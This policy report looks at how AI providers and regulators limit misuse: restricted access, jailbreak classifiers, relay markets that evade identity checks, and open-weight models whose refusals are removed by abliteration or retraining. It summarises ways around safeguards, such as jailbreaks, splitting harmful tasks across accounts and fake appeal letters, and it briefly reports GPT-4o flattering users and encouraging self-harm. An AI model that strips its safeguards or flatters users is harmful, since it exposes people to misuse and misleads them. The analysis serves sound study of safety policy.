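The controls above limit who can open an account or how long it lasts. Anthropic restricts its strongest hacking abilities by instead limiting what the product on general sale will do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in the Project Glasswing program could use it, for defensive work.

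In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that lets people doing security work verify their identity to get fewer restrictions.

A relay with a thousand Fable 5 accounts therefore still sells a model with the safeguards on. To sell Mythos 5, it would need a dishonest partner or a login stolen from a partner. A provider can watch this small group of named organizations much more closely than millions of subscribers. Restricted access is the only control in the table that a relay can't get around by buying more accounts.

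The protection depends on the classifiers, since a jailbreak that defeated all of them would give Fable 5's users much of what Mythos 5's partners have. Anthropic accepts that no model is likely to be fully jailbreak-proof, so it sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. That way, a small failure exposes only low-risk material. After the jailbreak that led to the export controls in June, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, an older model answers instead.

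Some evidence suggests that the restrictions work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. But Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of those nine months. The report also includes only a selection of the most notable cases Anthropic detected, so it excludes anyone who got past the safeguards unnoticed.

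### Does every check create a trade in evading it?

Qian argues that each new control creates a business in getting around it. Her argument has three premises: people in China will keep wanting Claude, sellers can buy the identities that Anthropic asks for, and a ban removes an account but not the customers who use it.

The record mostly supports her. In October 2026, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* relayed a report that the resale trade had expanded rapidly, six months after the photo checks began. By then, sellers on Telegram were offering accounts they described as already verified. The network of 20,000 accounts fits the third premise. Even Anthropic's publications can help evaders. Less than four hours after its October post on distillation, a Chinese blogger pointed out that the post also gave ordinary users hints on avoiding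 bans.

Her first premise is the weakest, because some demand depends on price. Programmers who came to Claude for a 90% discount can switch to a cheap Chinese model if the discount shrinks, and even those who stay will use less. For example, a student who spends $30 a month at a relay gets $300 worth of tokens at 10% of the list price, but only $50 worth at 60%. Anthropic would have cut her use by five sixths without closing the relay. The trade in evasion can therefore grow while use of Claude through it falls, because more of each customer's money goes to the people who supply faces, cards and phone numbers.

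It is unclear whether this has happened. The drop in harvested reasoning suggests that a provider can make large-scale evasion much less rewarding, but the figure comes from Anthropic and concerns distillers. By contrast, Poison Claude was still selling at a small fraction of the official price in summer 2026, but it seems to have relied on Amazon's free credits and may have avoided Anthropic's photo checks. A better test would compare the change in Claude's relay prices after April 2026 with the change for a model whose provider added no new check. If Claude's price rose more, the checks probably made Claude harder to supply.

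Qian's strongest point is that the methods that get a student to Claude would also work for a terrorist. Higher prices would do little to stop such a user, because someone planning one serious crime may need very few tokens. If he needs tokens with a list price of $20, a rise from 10% to 60% of that price costs him $10 more. The provider has to rely instead on controls that screen the request itself, which still apply when the request comes through a relay. These controls are weaker when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and sends them through different accounts.

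### Privacy, exclusion and bought faces

A photo check collects sensitive data from honest users, who can't change a face or passport as easily as a password if the data leaks. Persona holds the documents and selfies, while Anthropic sets the rules and can view the records when it reviews an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing, but may have to disclose it in response to a valid legal demand. Anthropic doesn't state on its help page how long Persona keeps the images. Checking only some users limits how many people face this risk.

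Some users say they lost their accounts after submitting identity documents. In Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Claude is available, describes losing his paid account as soon as he uploaded his passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported the same. Anthropic's published policy restricts access by location, not nationality, and some people with Chinese passports have passed verification.

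Anthropic hasn't explained these bans. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026) shows that in June Anthropic's help page still listed opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, and some of the Russians may have signed up before they moved. But a later version of the page dropped that list. The letter that one user in Georgia published didn't specify what he had done wrong, so an honest customer in his position couldn't correct the mistake.

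Appeals help both honest users and cheats recover banned accounts. Since 2024, Chinese forum users have shared an appeal template in which the writer pretends to be an American on a business trip to China. One person reportedly recovered an account by writing only that he used it for coding, while others waited months for a reply. If Anthropic asked for more proof, it would reject more false appeals, but honest users would have to hand over still more personal data.

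The people who sell their faces take on risks that Anthropic and the relay's customers do not. In an earlier trade of this kind, sellers collected iris scans in Cambodia and Kenya for accounts with Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, and sold them for under $30. Qian warns that buyers can reuse such data to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes, and that the person in the documents may face the legal consequences. A villager paid cash for a few minutes in front of a phone is unlikely to know this. If Anthropic later bans the account, he may also have trouble opening one of his own.

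These harms are easier to justify when a check restricts access to something dangerous. A security researcher who wants a model with fewer safeguards can reasonably expect questions about who she is, and a provider with few applicants can confirm her employer and work as well as her face. For cheap everyday coding, a provider can often get a similar effect by reducing free credit and limiting new accounts, which gives no one a reason to pay a villager for a face scan.

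## Limits on what open-weight models can do

None of these controls work on a model that people run on their own machines, because no provider sees the requests or can close the account. Whether anyone can still limit misuse after a developer publishes a model's weights depends on the model and the harm. Misuse is impossible to limit only if four things are all true: nobody can recall the copies, anyone can strip the safeguards for little money, the altered model is capable enough to cause the harm in question, and people can run it in private.

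### Recalling copies

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face.

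But a developer still decides whether to publish the next model, and can first offer it through its own servers to see how people misuse it. The Chinese lab Moonshot leaves very little time for this. It released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. In between, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. Moonshot released the follow-up, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 days before publishing its weights, which is long enough for a quick test but probably too short to learn how criminals would use the model.

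A downloaded copy also stops improving. A hacker who keeps last year's model will face software that defenders have since checked with newer models, so the copy becomes less useful. A copy that makes fake nudes, however, stays just as useful, because photos of the victims don't get harder to alter.

### Safeguards that survive tampering

Abliteration takes few resources, and some models' refusals are weak enough that it is hardly needed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The study comes from Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar result for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused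 a hacking task until the testers repeated the request.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove. One approach is to train the weights to resist retraining. Typically, the developer simulates an attacker's retraining many times and adjusts the weights so that the harmful skill returns as slowly as possible. A related method, "unlearning", is meant to erase knowledge from the model.

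Neither unlearning nor defenses against retraining work reliably yet. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning can hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, and that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that two well-known defenses were designed against retraining and had never been tested against abliteration. Claims of resistance are also hard to compare, because each team chooses its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Casper and colleagues think that someone with enough data and retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it require a lot of both.

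The other approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Its filter used a list of key terms drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. The stricter version of the filter removed the rest. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the ones it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

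The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on the unfiltered data. The filtered models did badly on questions about dangerous biology but as well as the others on unrelated tests. They withstood retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as models with other protections withstood.

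However, the models were small and not meant to compete with the best of their size, and the questions tested harmless stand-ins for knowledge about weapons. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

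Filtering training data also works better against some harms than others. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work for removing knowledge of whole fields of science, but not for shaping simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It would therefore do little to prevent erotic role-play, which seems to be the main use of uncensored models. Results are mixed even for technical knowledge, since an attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can work against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

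Moonshot has tried something similar with hacking. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 a lot of additional training, from which it removed material on cyberattacks. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

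The cuts therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. It still solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3. The cuts removed fewer than 10 of the 57 percentage points that the extra training would otherwise have added. Much of the remaining gain probably came from better general programming ability, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product.

K3.1 Pro inherited Kimi K3's existing knowledge, so its scores don't show how well filtering from the start would work. They also don't show how easily someone could restore the missing skills by retraining. A hacker can also choose another model. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks, so Moonshot achieves little by holding back these skills unless its competitors do the same.

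### How far behind open-weight models are

Removing refusals adds no ability, so an uncensored model is roughly as capable as the open-weight model it came from. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

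Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different general index. AISI measured only hacking, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests, eight with secret questions and nine with public ones.

| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
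| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, secret questions | 8–10 months |

Open-weight models do better on public questions, perhaps because those questions or similar ones end up in their training data. The shorter gaps in the table may therefore understate how far these models lag behind closed ones. Raschka also counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, but its developer may have had an equally good model for months before that.

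An open-weight model that is slightly behind in general ability can be far behind in a particular skill. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out, but in the British and American test it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Such a gap can narrow quickly. Three months later, K3.1 Pro more than doubled Kimi K3's score on Moonshot's hacking test. AISI found that the hacking gap had already shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025.

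For many harms, the gap between open-weight and closed models no longer matters. Open-weight models have been able to write scam messages and erotic scenes for years, so people who want these lose little by using a model that is four months behind. Other harms may need an ability that open-weight models don't have yet, such as reliably guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon. For these, the gap gives governments time to prepare. If a closed model gained that ability in January and the gap was four months, governments would have until about May before open-weight models had it too.

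In hacking, a lead can stay useful for longer because defenders can keep using it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3, which the same researchers also consider strong at building attacks, came out about four months later. That head start is valuable if companies fix the flaws and users install the fixes in time.

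Security fixes can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) took fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users, and gave them to GLM-5.3. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 in computing. A better model would not have let defenders prevent this, but Mozilla could give attackers less time by delivering updates sooner.

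Open-weight models can partly make up for lower ability with lower prices. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Repeated attempts help only with tasks that the cheaper model sometimes gets right.

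### Running a model in private

A model can answer at a useful speed only if its weights, also called parameters, fit in a computer's fast memory. A common compressed format uses half a byte for each parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.5 gigabytes, and one with a trillion needs 500 gigabytes. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters.

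| Parameters | Memory at half a byte each | Server graphics cards needed (80 GB each) | Download time at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 | 18 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | 11 hours |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1,400 GB | 18 | 31 hours |

These are minimum figures, because the conversation also takes up memory. The largest models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which saves computing time, but that part changes from token to token, so all the weights have to be accessible. A user can keep some of them on disk, but each answer then takes much longer.

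People can therefore run a model with 27 billion parameters in private, since it fits on a good gaming GPU. Far fewer can do so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it needs 18 server GPUs and most people would have to rent them. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per GPU, renting them would cost $36 an hour, which is too much for someone who wants to chat every evening but trivial for a ransomware gang. Some criminals will use a stolen cloud account instead. A company that rents out servers knows who is paying, or at least whose payment card it is charging, but it doesn't usually inspect what its customers run.

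For most people, the easiest way to use a very large uncensored model is through a company that hosts it, as the start-up Abliteration does with GLM-5.3. Such a host has the same control over its customers as the provider of a closed model has. The size of the strongest open-weight models thus gives regulators some control over how people use them.

Hosts would be a weak chokepoint, however, because it is easy to start a hosting service. Anyone who can rent 18 GPUs can offer Kimi K3.1 Pro with the refusals removed, operate from a country that ignores complaints, and take payment in cryptocurrency. Regulators could put pressure on the cloud companies that hosts rent from, but those companies would have to find out which of their many customers run uncensored models. Strict rules for hosts would probably make large uncensored models more expensive and less reliable for casual users, but not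 affect a gang that rents its own servers. The rules may also become less effective as small models improve, because a gaming card may eventually be enough for work that now requires a data center.

### What hosts forbid and what EU law requires

Sites that distribute model files never see how people use the files, so they can only decide which ones to offer. Lin and colleagues consider uncensored models a violation of Hugging Face's content policy, but they found that the site acts only when a user reports a model. Thousands of abliterated models are publicly available, so a lack of refusals is evidently not enough to get a model removed. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that hosts can limit access to models trained specifically for "harmful purposes", according to Michigan Public. That description fits a model trained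 to write malware better than a general-purpose model with its refusals removed.

Hugging Face sometimes restricts access to models it hosts. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on a message board full of hate speech, but people had already made copies. Other hosts have different rules. Civitai, for example, banned models of real people.

A takedown on one site often leaves copies on others, because many hosting platforms import models from Hugging Face. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, is also working to keep his program available in case sites like Hugging Face remove abliterated models. Anyone with the program and an original model could then recreate a deleted version. This takes minutes on an ordinary computer for a small model but requires expensive hardware for one with a trillion parameters, so takedowns of the largest models would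 inconvenience people more.

European Union law places few duties on most people who modify a model. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

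Hardly any hobbyist comes close to the threshold of a third of the original training. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the heaviest retraining used 300 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion, or about 0.05%. Reaching a third would have taken roughly 183 billion tokens. Abliteration needs no retraining. The threshold exempts thousands of businesses that adapt models for their own use, but because it is based on the amount of retraining rather than the danger of the result, it also exempts nearly everyone who makes uncensored models. Makers of uncensored models could still be responsible under other rules, such as the EU's ban on AI systems for sexual images.

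### Who pays for the controls

Open release has benefits that closed models can't fully match. AISI points out that an organization can run an open-weight model without sending data to the model's developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has little commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has chosen appealing cases, but AISI also uses open weights for some of its safety research. Abliteration came out of research that required access to the weights.

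People who value these uses object that controls mainly burden those who obey them. If Hugging Face deleted every uncensored model, a court clerk summarizing rape cases would lose a useful tool, while a criminal gang would keep its copies. The objection is strong for small models, which a determined person can easily replace. It is weaker for models so large that the gang would also struggle to store, edit and run them.

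The objection is weaker against filtering the training data. Removing texts about making viruses more infectious takes nothing away from a farmer who uses the model on his phone, though it makes the model less useful to a virologist. A security tester may likewise find Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful than the version Moonshot held back. Developers could give such people an unfiltered version after checking their identity, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But a company would then decide who deserves the full model, which is the kind of power Weidmann objects to.
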